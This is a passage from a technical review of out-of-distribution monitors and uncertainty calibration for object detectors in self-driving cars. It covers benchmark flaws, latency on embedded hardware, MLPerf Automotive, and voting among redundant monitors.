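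One image can also contain twenty familiar cars and an unfamiliar mattress. *UNI-OOD* notes that most of the recent detectors of unfamiliar images that combine vision and language models assume a single dominant object per image. Scoring each box separately avoids that assumption, but street images are full of bins, benches and other unlabelled objects, which a detector learns to treat as background. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues that background and unfamiliar objects can't be clearly separated unless someone has labelled every pixel of the training images. A box around a bin could therefore count as either a false detection or a useful find.

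A detector can also assign the right class but put the box in the wrong place. Probabilistic detectors therefore estimate a spread for each coordinate. Suppose one places a car 20 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the spread is right, the true distance is within 0.2 metres of the estimate about 95% of the time. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it is in that range only about 38% of the time, and the planner may leave too little room.

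In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found such a mismatch in a lidar detector and significantly reduced it with three recalibration methods. Position and size are continuous, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out, so researchers can't test a detector's uncertainty about them by counting right and wrong answers.

The class confidence may also be reliable for some boxes and unreliable for others, such as small ones at the edge of the image. To measure this, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) divides confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five ranges each. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 bins, so a test set with 10,000 boxes would average only about three per bin.

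### A detector that may refuse an image

Oksuz and colleagues, who worked at the British company Five AI, combined these concerns in one test. Their "self-aware" detector must accept or reject each image, and give calibrated confidences for the boxes in the images it accepts. For the driving version, they trained detectors on nuImages and tested them on BDD100K, another collection of road scenes. The detectors had to follow these rules:

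| Test images | Required decision |
|---|---|
| 45,000 BDD100K images | Accept |
| The same images with mild or medium noise, blur, fog or other corruptions | Accept |
| The same images with severe corruptions | Free choice, with boxes scored if the detector accepts |
| 110,000 images without any known class | Reject |

A detector gives a confidence for each box but not for the whole image, so the researchers took 1 − p as the uncertainty of a box with confidence p and tried several ways to combine these values. The table shows how well each method separated the BDD100K images from those without known classes. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, while ATSS does both in one pass.

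| Image uncertainty | AUROC, Faster R-CNN | AUROC, ATSS |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all boxes | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Mean over all boxes | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Mean of the three most certain boxes | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Most certain box only | 96.0% | 95.7% |

Adding up the uncertainties of the boxes in an image did worse than guessing, probably because a busy but familiar street produces many boxes and therefore a high total. In the version with everyday photographs, Oksuz and colleagues also tried two probabilistic detectors. The spread of the box coordinates separated the images less well (AUROCs of 85.0% to 87.7%) than class confidence did (94.1%).

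The images to reject came from general photographs, pictures of plants and animals, and close-ups of house numbers. Rejecting these is easier than finding one strange object in an ordinary street. If a detector recognises three cars with confidences of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92, the image uncertainty is (0.05 + 0.07 + 0.08)/3 = 0.067. A mattress in front of the cars doesn't change that value, whether the detector ignores it or draws a low-confidence box around it. The rule can detect that the camera no longer shows a road, but it is unsuitable for finding lost cargo.

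To set the threshold without real unfamiliar images, the researchers blacked out all labelled objects in the validation images and treated the altered images as ones to reject. They chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of the shares of familiar and unfamiliar images that the detector handles correctly. The paper's definition uses the false positive rate, but presumably means one minus that rate.

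The test then scores the boxes with localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). LRP adds the number of false boxes, the number of missed objects and the placement errors of correct boxes, then divides the sum by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. With a required IoU of 0.5, a correct box with an IoU of 0.8 has a placement error of (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A detector that finds seven of ten objects with such boxes, misses three and adds two false boxes has an LRP of (2 + 3 + 7 × 0.4)/12 = 0.65.

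For calibration, Oksuz and colleagues introduced the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE). It uses confidence bins in the same way as ECE and computes, for each class,

LaECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |conf_b − precision_b × IoU_b|

where precision_b is the share of boxes in bin b that are correct and IoU_b is the average overlap of the correct ones. If 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct and their average IoU is 0.8, the confidence should be 0.72.

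The final score, detection awareness quality (DAQ), is the harmonic mean of three values: balanced accuracy, the quality of the boxes on ordinary test images, and the quality on corrupted ones. Each quality value is itself the harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 − LaECE. The two detectors got these results on the driving data:

| | Faster R-CNN | ATSS |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of rejection | 91.0% | 85.8% |
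| Box quality, ordinary images | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Box quality, corrupted images | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| DAQ | 43.0% | 44.7% |

ATSS ranked first although it was worse at deciding which images to reject. Rejection performance hardly affects the harmonic mean because the box scores are much lower. Even if Faster R-CNN had accepted and rejected every image correctly, its DAQ would have risen only to 43.6%, still below that of ATSS. Balanced accuracy is a better metric for comparing monitors on a fixed detector, because DAQ mostly reflects how well the detector draws its boxes.

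That ability fell sharply when the data changed. Faster R-CNN's LRP error was 54.3% on nuImages and 73.1% on BDD100K, even though both contain ordinary road scenes. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that detectors that perform this poorly need extra care before use in safety-critical systems.

### How calibration tests favoured the wrong methods

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) examined how other researchers had tested the calibration of detectors. The usual measure, D-ECE, compares a detector's confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct. Most papers compute it only for boxes with a confidence above 0.30 but measure accuracy on the 100 most confident boxes per image, whereas a car would run its detector at only one threshold at a time.

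The choice of threshold also affects the ranking. Cal-DETR, which changes the training to improve calibration, was best at 0.30, but simple temperature scaling clearly beat it at every other threshold tested. Among ordinary detectors, the one that ranked last at 0.30 had the best D-ECE at 0.70.

The reference methods had also received unfair treatment. Post-hoc calibration adjusts the confidences of a finished detector, using separate labelled images. Earlier papers had chosen these images from a different dataset than the test images. Kuzucu and colleagues tried both options on COCO with the same detector, Deformable DETR:

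| Method | Images used for calibration | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR | None, as it works during training | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. It made calibration worse when fitted to images unlike those in the test, but easily beat Cal-DETR when fitted to images similar to the test images.

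Earlier researchers had trained the detectors on Cityscapes for only 50 passes through the data, although its training set is about 40 times smaller than COCO's. The published D-ECE was 13.8 for ordinary Deformable DETR and 8.4 for Cal-DETR. With four times as many passes and larger images, the values fell to 2.9 and 4.0, so Cal-DETR had appeared better because Deformable DETR was undertrained.

D-ECE also doesn't measure how well a correct box fits. In one street image, two cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. If a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, D-ECE is lowest when the detector gives them confidences of 1 and 0. Kuzucu and colleagues want the confidences to be 0.74 and 0.48, because a poorly placed box still indicates that a car is there. Their measure, LaECE₀, compares average confidence with average IoU in each bin. LaACE₀ compares confidence with IoU for each box,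 then averages the differences.

They also introduced a version of Platt scaling for detectors, which adjusts a confidence p with two learned numbers, a and b:

p_cal = σ(a · σ⁻¹(p) + b)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the errors on road scenes, in per cent. TCD is another method that works during training.

| Method | LaECE₀, ordinary images | LaECE₀, corrupted images | LaECE₀, foggy images | LaACE₀, ordinary images |
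|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 20.3 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 26.0 |
| TCD | 16.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 25.3 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 23.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 23.7 |

The two post-hoc methods clearly have the lowest LaECE₀, even in fog, but they improve individual boxes only a little, as the last column shows. If two boxes each have a confidence of 0.5 and their IoUs are 0.1 and 0.9, their average is perfectly calibrated, but each confidence is wrong by 0.4. After isotonic regression, the confidence of a box still differs from its IoU by almost 24 percentage points on average. Post-hoc calibration can also fail when the scenery changes a lot. On everyday photographs from another dataset, isotonic regression raised LaECE₀ from 16.4 to 17.2.

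Calibration makes a detector's confidence scores easier to interpret, but it can't recover objects the detector missed. Co-DETR, the best-calibrated of 14 detectors on COCO, found only 77.3% of the objects at its chosen threshold.

IoU is also a weak standard for small objects, because an error of one pixel lowers it much more than for large ones. If a box four pixels wide is shifted sideways by one pixel, its IoU is 3/5 = 0.6, whereas the same shift of a 40-pixel box gives 39/41 = 0.95. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) therefore replaces IoU for tiny people in infrared images from drones. The paper describes IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles, which is reasonable for nearby traffic but less so for a pedestrian 150 metres ahead.

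### Known objects among the unknown ones

Most tests of OOD monitors for object detectors use a benchmark that Du and others published in 2022. Researchers train a detector on BDD100K or Pascal VOC and run it on images from COCO and Open Images that supposedly contain none of the training classes. They count every box in those images as wrong and every box in the ordinary test images as right, so nobody has to check whether a box fits an object.

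Montoya and colleagues inspected the images and found that many contain training classes. Some show people, labelled or not, and some show a dining table, a Pascal VOC class, with labels only for the cutlery and food. If the detector correctly finds a person in one of these images, the benchmark counts the monitor as wrong unless it rejects the box. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), by Wu, He and colleagues, puts the share of such objects at up to 13%.

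That is enough to distort the results. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes in the supposedly unfamiliar images, and 130 of them correctly mark known objects. A perfect monitor rejects the other 870. In this benchmark, FPR95 is the share of those 1,000 boxes that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the boxes in the ordinary images. If it can't distinguish the 130 boxes from correct boxes in the ordinary images, it accepts about 124 of them, so its FPR95 is about 12% instead of 0. Its AUROC is 0.87 + 0.13/2 = 0.935, so a monitor with a higher published value may be wrongly rejecting people.

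The benchmark also ignores images in which the detector draws no box. A Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the Open Images pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures, so the published AUROC for the Open Images set covers only about 40% of its images. A detector that overlooks a camel isn't penalized, because the monitor has no box to assess.

To correct this, Montoya and colleagues removed images that contained known classes, first by their labels and then by looking at each image. Their benchmark has 7,767 images in three groups. For a detector trained on Pascal VOC, "near" images contain objects that resemble a known class, such as a fox or a zebra, and "far" images contain less similar objects. The "farther" images are for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose street scenes differ more from the test images.

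They also compared the boxes with the labelled unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the detector finds and the monitor flags as unknown. A separate measure, normalised open-set error, gives the share that the system reports as a known class. AUROC showed no consistent difference between the groups, but unknown recall did:

| Images | Unknown objects correctly flagged |
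|---|---|
| Near | About 14% |
| Farther, monitors using output scores, alone or with features | About 3% |
| Farther, monitors using features or hidden activations | About 9% |

Image classifiers usually have more trouble with unknown classes that resemble the known ones (near classes) than with those that don't (far classes). In this comparison, detectors found near objects more often than far ones, which they mostly ignored, but also mistook them for known classes more often. Monitors that use features may have a real advantage over those that use output scores on farther images, but the averages cover different detectors, because YOLOv8 doesn't provide a feature vector for each box and Montoya and colleagues could test only output scores on it.

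A recall of 3% may be less serious for a car than it sounds, because the test images are general photographs and include objects that a driving function can safely ignore, such as spoons. The result also depends on the confidence threshold, which the researchers set for the best accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would give the monitor more boxes to examine. Unlabelled objects remain a problem too, because flagging one counts as a false alarm. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting AUROC alongside the new measures.

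Wu, He and colleagues argue that better scoring functions bring only small gains, and that the whole development process needs rethinking. One way to change that process is to train detectors with artificial unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) paints such objects into street images and tests the detector on OoDIS, a benchmark for detecting individual unknown objects in road scenes. The detector's scores depend strongly on object size. On the RoadAnomaly images, it scored 3.7 for small objects, 13.6 for medium ones and 60.9 for large ones.

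Twenty of the object types used in training, nine types of road debris and eleven types of animals, also occur in the test images. The scores therefore measure how well the detector finds types of objects it was trained to flag, and may overstate how well it would find others. The paper also reports that real unlabelled objects in the training images interfere with learning the new "unknown" class, because the detector learns to treat them as background.

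### A monitor tested with Volvo Cars

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a test closer to a carmaker's own work. Volvo Cars supervised and funded the project. Chen and Wang trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on 32,608 street images from seven maps of the driving simulator CARLA. The detector had a mean average precision of 94% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

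Their monitor measures the Euclidean distance between the features of a new image and those of the training data:

d(x, y) = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

They considered features from ResNet-50, from a standard YOLO network and from their own trained detector. They chose their own detector because its features match what the monitored network uses, and the car computes them anyway. The thesis gives no results for the other two. It measured these distances:

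| Images | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Town10, a city map used in training | 180–200 |
| Town10 with added noise | Slightly higher |
| Other CARLA towns | 220–260 |
| "Irrelevant" photographs from COCO | 260–280 |

Chen and Wang then added more than 20 levels of Gaussian noise, which makes the whole image grainy, and mosaic noise, which turns it into coarse blocks. As the distance rose, the detector's average IoU fell with both kinds of noise, more steeply with Gaussian. In this test, the distance was therefore a useful sign of how badly noise had damaged an image.

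The thesis set a threshold of 240 and tested it on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the images that the monitor rejected raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. The thesis correctly calculates this as a 24.6% improvement, but the detector found almost nothing in the images that remained. A stricter threshold would reject more of these images.

It would also reject more images from the other towns, which the thesis treats as out-of-distribution. But the detector was trained on seven maps, so those towns probably include scenes like its training data. Even 240 lies in the middle of their range. The thesis doesn't report how well the detector works on the rejected town images, so an engineer can't tell how much useful detection would be lost by using the monitor.

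The COCO photographs have the same flaw as the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues corrected. Chen and Wang took 500 images for each COCO category, including cars, buses and people, which their detector is meant to find. They ran no other OOD method on the same images and list this comparison as future work. Their images and detector would be a good basis for it, with the detector's own confidence as the first baseline.

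### Finding unknown objects in lidar scans

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A detector then draws three-dimensional boxes around the objects in the cloud. Distant objects have very few points. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a crate 70 centimetres wide and high gets about 200 points at 10 metres but only about eight at 50 metres. A benchmark that counts only objects with at least ten points would leave out the crate at 50 metres, which a car at 100 km/h reaches in less than two seconds.

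Researchers also have to obtain the unknown objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that no dedicated driving dataset existed for this task, so the researchers who introduced the task had created a synthetic one. Inserting an object into a lidar scan is harder than pasting one into a photograph, because a real object blocks the laser and the points behind it must also be removed. Otherwise, a monitor could learn to recognise the impossible points instead of the object.

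The 2024 paper instead proposes a benchmark based on nuScenes, a large collection of recorded drives, with an evaluation protocol meant to reflect real use more closely. Using recorded objects avoids insertion errors, but researchers must control what the detector sees in training. If they remove only the labels for pushchairs and leave the pushchairs in the training scans, the detector learns to treat them as background. Removing every scan that contains a pushchair avoids this but leaves less training data for the known classes.

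*HD-OOD3D* (2024) compares two ways to detect unknown objects. An open-set detector has an extra output class for them, whereas an OOD monitor adds a score to each box from an ordinary detector. The paper uses the monitor because earlier open-set detectors had become worse at finding known classes. It also examines how evaluation settings affect the results and compares ways to generate training data for unknown objects. The two 2024 papers each introduce their own protocol, so an engineer would need to run their methods under the same settings to rank them, rather than rely on the published scores.

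A monitor that scores a lidar detector's boxes can't flag an object the detector drew no box around. TRIM is a lidar monitor trained to recognise these missed objects, but it raises too many false alarms for use in a car.

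## How do computing cost and the combination of mechanisms change the comparison?

Lidar monitors such as TRIM can slightly reduce false alarms by using more frames, and uncertainty estimates often improve with more networks. Both take time and memory on a computer that also has to run perception, planning and control. Combining several monitors takes more of both, and it helps less if the monitors miss the same inputs.

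### What to measure on the car's computer

A car has to meet its deadline on every frame, so an average time is not enough to judge a safety mechanism. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for train doors that ran on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small embedded computer from NVIDIA. It took 4.98 milliseconds on average, 6.52 at the 95th percentile and 8.92 at most. These differences hardly matter for a train door, which takes several seconds to open or close. But a car whose engineers had reserved five milliseconds for such a monitor could often miss its deadline. The 8.92 milliseconds is also the longest time in just one test, and a longer test might include a slower run.

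Processing times also rise when other programs share the computer. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a drone's vision network took 0.18 seconds per image when it ran alone on a Jetson Orin NX, and 0.21 seconds when the flight controller ran on the same board. Running several copies of the network on staggered images gave more estimates per second, but the estimates were older on average when they arrived. The board's speed also depended on the air temperature, so times measured in a cool laboratory may not hold in a car that has been parked in the sun.

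The network that is faster on a desktop computer may not be faster in the car. *AurigaNet* (2026) compares networks that handle several driving tasks at once. On a desktop graphics card, YOLOP processed 362 frames a second and the AurigaNet network processed 217. On a Jetson Orin NX, YOLOP processed 4.0 and AurigaNet 5.1. Part of the drop occurs because the desktop figures cover only the network, while the Jetson figures cover the whole computation. The tests also used 32-bit numbers throughout, and lower precision typically makes such networks 1.5 to 2 times faster.

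How much delay a car can afford depends on the situation. If an object is at distance d, the car drives at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, the time left for the network and its monitor is

t = d/v − v/(2a) − t_fallback

where t_fallback is the time needed to request the fallback and build up brake pressure. Suppose the network misreads a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, so that braking depends on the monitor's alarm. At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and 0.3 seconds for the fallback, 0.13 seconds remain. If the network and monitor take 0.28 seconds instead, the car starts braking about two metres too late and hits the pedestrian at roughly 21 km/h.

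Some monitors also need several frames before they raise an alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a monitor that accumulates evidence that a network's predictions of other road users' paths have become unreliable. On three traffic datasets, its detection delay was 15–35% shorter than that of the best earlier method of this kind. If the earlier method needed 20 frames at 30 frames a second, a 35% reduction would save almost a quarter of a second, which is more than engineers could usually save by making the computation faster.

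### One pass, ten networks or a hundred dropout passes

Recent measurements on embedded hardware show how much the method families differ in the computing resources they use. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) measured time and energy on a Jetson AGX Orin for networks that estimate the distance at every pixel of a single camera's image. The basic network took 27 milliseconds per image and 138 MB of memory. The table shows what each uncertainty method added, along with its calibration error on unfamiliar indoor scenes. This error is the gap between the predicted probability that a distance estimate is within 25% of the true value and the share of pixels where it is.

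| Method | Added energy per image | Added memory | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output for noise, one pass | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 0.24 |
| Evidential network, one pass | 30 mJ | 0.03 MB | 0.22 |
| Ten dropout passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 0.24 |
| Ten networks that share most weights | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB | 0.22 |
| Ensemble of ten separate networks | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 0.17 |
| Extra output for noise, plus comparison across frames | 61 mJ | 0.24 MB | 0.13 |

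The ensemble added 252 milliseconds per image, bringing the total to 0.28 seconds, the same delay as in the pedestrian example. At that rate, a filter that waits for three suspicious frames in a row would need more than 0.8 seconds. The extra output for noise added only two milliseconds. At 30 images a second, the ensemble would need an extra 56 watts, almost twice the 30 watts the researchers had set the board for.

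Dropout has the worst trade-off in this comparison. It needs less memory than the ensemble but uses as much energy, and its calibration error is the same as that of a single pass with an extra output. The 2020 Fraunhofer benchmark used 100 dropout passes. At 28 milliseconds each, they would take 2.8 seconds on this board, during which time a car at 100 km/h travels 78 metres.

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which compares the distances predicted for the same surface in successive frames and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The comparison added about 23 milliseconds on the board's ordinary processor. The method had the lowest calibration error in the table, but it assumes that the scene doesn't move and that the camera's position is known. Traffic constantly violates the first assumption, since a pedestrian who moves between frames also changes the measured distance.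 Sudhakar and colleagues leave moving objects to future work. Their times are averages, so an engineer would still need the times for the slowest cases.

The cost of several predictions depends on how much of the network they share. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, a study with Mercedes-Benz, tested a detector with two main stages. An encoder extracts features from the image, and a decoder turns them into boxes. All the methods shared one encoder and repeated only the decoder, which gave these results on Cityscapes:

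| Method | Decoder time | Detection quality (PDQ) | Calibration error (D-ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 10.7 ms | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Five dropout predictions in parallel | 18.4 ms | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Five separately trained decoders, one after another | 53.4 ms | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| Dropout combined with five sets of object queries | 18.4 ms | 21.4 | 10.4 |

PDQ is higher when boxes are accurate and the estimates of their uncertainty are realistic. Object queries are learned starting points from which the decoder searches for objects. Yang and colleagues' combined method, in the last row, gives each prediction its own set of queries. Without dropout, PDQ was 17.5 with three sets and 19.7 with nine, so most of the benefit came from the first few sets.

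Here, dropout nearly matches the ensemble's PDQ score in about a third of the computing time. The times come from a workstation graphics card, which can do much more work in parallel than a small car computer, where dropout's speed advantage could shrink. The shared encoder also has a drawback that these scores don't measure separately. If it loses the features of a half-hidden pedestrian, all five predictions are made without them.

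Sharing features can also reduce the computation that other monitors need. In *Visual Perception Engine* (2025), one shared network with eight task-specific outputs ran 2.3 times as fast on a Jetson AGX Orin as eight separate models. A monitor that reads features the car already computes should therefore add less computation than one with its own network, but it also depends more on the network it checks.

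Some methods don't fit on the target hardware. *TCUQ* (2025), a study of uncertainty estimates on microcontrollers, reports storage, peak memory and delay for each method and marks configurations that exceed the available memory. A comparison for cars could do the same, so that engineers don't choose the most accurate method when the car can't run it.

### Does MLPerf Automotive test safety mechanisms?

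*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark for the speed of car computers, created by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark's first version, v0.5, had the first three tasks in the table, and v1.0 added the other two. To submit a result, a company must keep a given share of the reference model's accuracy. The last column shows how long the reference models took on data-centre graphics cards, at the percentile given for each task.

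| Task | Reference model | Share of accuracy to keep | Latency percentile | Reference latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in an image | SSD | 99.9% | 99.9 | 592 ms |
| Labelling every pixel | DeepLabv3+ | 99.9% | 99.9 | 1,728 ms |
| Finding objects in 3D with six cameras | BEVFormer-tiny | 99% | 99.9 | 100 ms |
| End-to-end driving | UniAD | 99% | 99.9 | 614 ms |
| In-car language assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 90 | 58 ms |

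In one scenario, the benchmark software sends the next input as soon as the computer finishes the last one. In the other, it sends inputs at a fixed rate, such as 15 frames a second. The "closed" division bans retraining, stored results and preparation tailored to the test, so that differences come from the hardware and its software. Companies may still convert a finished model to lower-precision numbers. The "open" division also allows retraining and different models.

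The 99.9th percentile of latency is a much stricter measure than the average. When Shojaei and colleagues ran SSD on a newer card, the average was 76–78 milliseconds and the 99.9th percentile was 103–107. They chose this percentile because a valid run takes about a day, whereas a run for a higher percentile could take weeks. One frame in a thousand can still be slower than the 99.9th percentile, which is about one every 67 seconds at 15 frames a second, and the percentile doesn't limit how slow that frame can be.

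None of the five tasks scores a monitor, an uncertainty estimate or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that lower-precision numbers can greatly weaken a softmax monitor. A company could therefore meet the accuracy rule by submitting a fast, low-precision model that keeps 99.9% of its accuracy, even if its confidence scores no longer separate right from wrong outputs.

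Shojaei and colleagues report strong signs that carmakers and suppliers already use the benchmark's tasks when they request quotations for hardware. A chip chosen this way may be just fast enough for the five tasks and have no time left to run a monitor. The organisers plan to add measurements of power and of accuracy on rare and difficult objects. They could also time each perception task with and without a standard monitor, which would show how much time the monitor adds at the 99.9th percentile.

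### Two ways to combine three detectors

Pitale and colleagues propose running several detectors in parallel and combining their outputs by vote. They describe a one-out-of-three voter, which raises an alarm when any detector does. This suits functions for which a miss is unacceptable. They also describe a two-out-of-three voter, which requires alarms from at least two detectors and suits functions for which unnecessary interruptions do more harm.

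Suppose each detector misses a share m of the bad inputs and raises a false alarm on a share f of the good ones. If the detectors err independently, the voters have these rates:

| | Missed bad inputs | False alarms on good inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One out of three | m³ | 1 − (1 − f)³ |
| Two out of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 3f² − 2f³ |

If each detector misses 10% of bad inputs (m) and raises false alarms on 5% of good ones (f), the one-out-of-three voter misses 0.1% of bad inputs but raises false alarms on 14.3% of good ones. The two-out-of-three voter misses 2.8% and raises false alarms on 0.7%, so both of its error rates are lower than a single detector's.

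Pitale and colleagues want detectors whose outputs the voter can compare with little further processing. Their example design combines reject classes with a monitor based on an isolation forest or the local outlier factor. They mention that a learned algorithm could choose between the two voting rules while the car drives, but they don't test this, and the algorithm could choose wrongly.

*Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, describes a small experiment with a radio-controlled model car. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, then passed control to a steering network trained for that case. Initial tests away from the track showed a significant improvement over a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong steering network.

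### When the detectors miss the same inputs

The figures for both voters depend on the detectors being independent, which Pitale and colleagues hope to approximate by using detectors with different formulas. Different formulas are a weak basis for independence because an isolation forest and a local outlier factor, for example, can both take the same hidden activations as input. If a pedestrian behind a parcel trolley produces ordinary activations, neither detector will find anything unusual.

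Suppose half of each detector's misses are inputs that all three miss. These inputs make up 5% of all bad inputs, and no voting rule can catch them. If the remaining misses are independent, the one-out-of-three voter misses 5.0% of bad inputs and the two-out-of-three voter misses 5.8%. The next table also assumes that half of each detector's false alarms are common to all three.

| | One out of three: missed | One out of three: false alarms | Two out of three: missed | Two out of three: false alarms |
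|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Half of all errors common | 5.0% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

With independent errors, the one-out-of-three voter misses one twenty-eighth as many bad inputs as the other voter, which may justify its false alarms. With shared errors, it catches less than one more bad input in a hundred and still raises more than three times as many false alarms. An engineer who wrongly assumes that errors are independent could therefore choose the wrong voter and overestimate its safety.

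Experience with ordinary software suggests that some overlap is normal. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, including a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson. Using diverse programs could bring significant gains, but usually far smaller ones than if the programs had failed independently. Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others had similar results. One explanation is that some parts of a task are hard for everybody, so separate teams make similar mistakes.

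Detectors can miss the same inputs this way even if they share no code or data. Suppose 20% of bad inputs are hard, and each detector misses 40% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Each detector still misses 10% overall. All three miss 0.4³ = 6.4% of the hard inputs, so the one-out-of-three voter misses about 1.3% of all bad inputs, 13 times the 0.1% expected if errors were independent.

The experiments on ordinary software can't show how large the overlap is for neural-network monitors, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise measuring it where possible. They suggest varying the training data, network designs and development tools, and using sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels. One of their examples is a converted golf cart that measures distance with both a lidar and a stereo camera. Two channels that disagree can't form a majority, so the cart relies on the lidar and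 uses the camera as a check.

If three monitors each have a miss rate of 10%, a one-out-of-three voter could have a miss rate from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. To measure that overlap, researchers would have to publish which test inputs each monitor missed, or at least how many each pair and all three missed together.

Redundancy can also work with a single network. Safety-critical computers often run the same calculation two or three times and treat any difference in the results as a hardware fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* adapts this to tasks such as object detection with a camera. The software alters the input slightly for each run, for instance by adding random noise, and compares the meaning of the outputs instead of every bit. Two boxes might count as agreeing if both mark a pedestrian in nearly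 the same place. The method is meant to catch random hardware faults and some of the network's own mistakes, on almost any computer.

If a car already runs its detector twice to catch hardware faults, using a noisy copy of the input to check the detector's output could add little computation. The check is likely to help most with outputs that a small change can overturn. A network that has firmly learned to classify half-hidden upright shapes as bollards will probably make the same mistake on every noisy copy.

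### Three stacked monitors on a landing aircraft

The runway study by Dario and colleagues measured how well a combination of monitors performs. Its figures don't carry over to road traffic because it covers an aviation case, with one runway per image and precise data on the aircraft's position. The ODD monitor first checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor then checks the image. The detector runs only after these two checks, and the out-of-model-scope monitor checks the detector's internal values. Any of the three monitors can reject the image, as in a one-out-of-three voter.

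This order saves computing on average, since the detector needn't run on images that the first two monitors reject. It doesn't shorten the worst case, because an accepted image passes through every stage. On unaltered images, the combinations had these results:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
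| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues take the near-additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The result is consistent with nearly independent misses, since full independence would give 51%, based on each monitor's separate results.

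But monitors that reject images at random also miss errors independently of each other, and the ODD and OOD monitors were only slightly better than random. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught errors on another 2.3% of images but also rejected another 10.8% that the detector got right, or 4.7 false alarms for each additional error caught. The images that the other two had accepted contained the same ratio of images the detector got right to images it got wrong, so on this test, rejecting the same number of them at random would have worked equally well.

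The OOD monitor mattered much more when the researchers corrupted the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths. This did not change the position data, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows results for the medium strength, with every value as a share of all images.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Caught by OOD monitor | Caught by out-of-model-scope monitor | Caught by both together | Right outputs rejected by both together |
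|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% | 12.8% | 44.7% | 53.9% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 5.7% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3.7% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

With defocus blur and noise, the pair caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. In fog, it rejected about four fifths of the images that the detector got right. The out-of-model-scope monitor added almost nothing in most rows. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the detector's internal values, so a disturbance that disrupts the detector can also disrupt its monitor.

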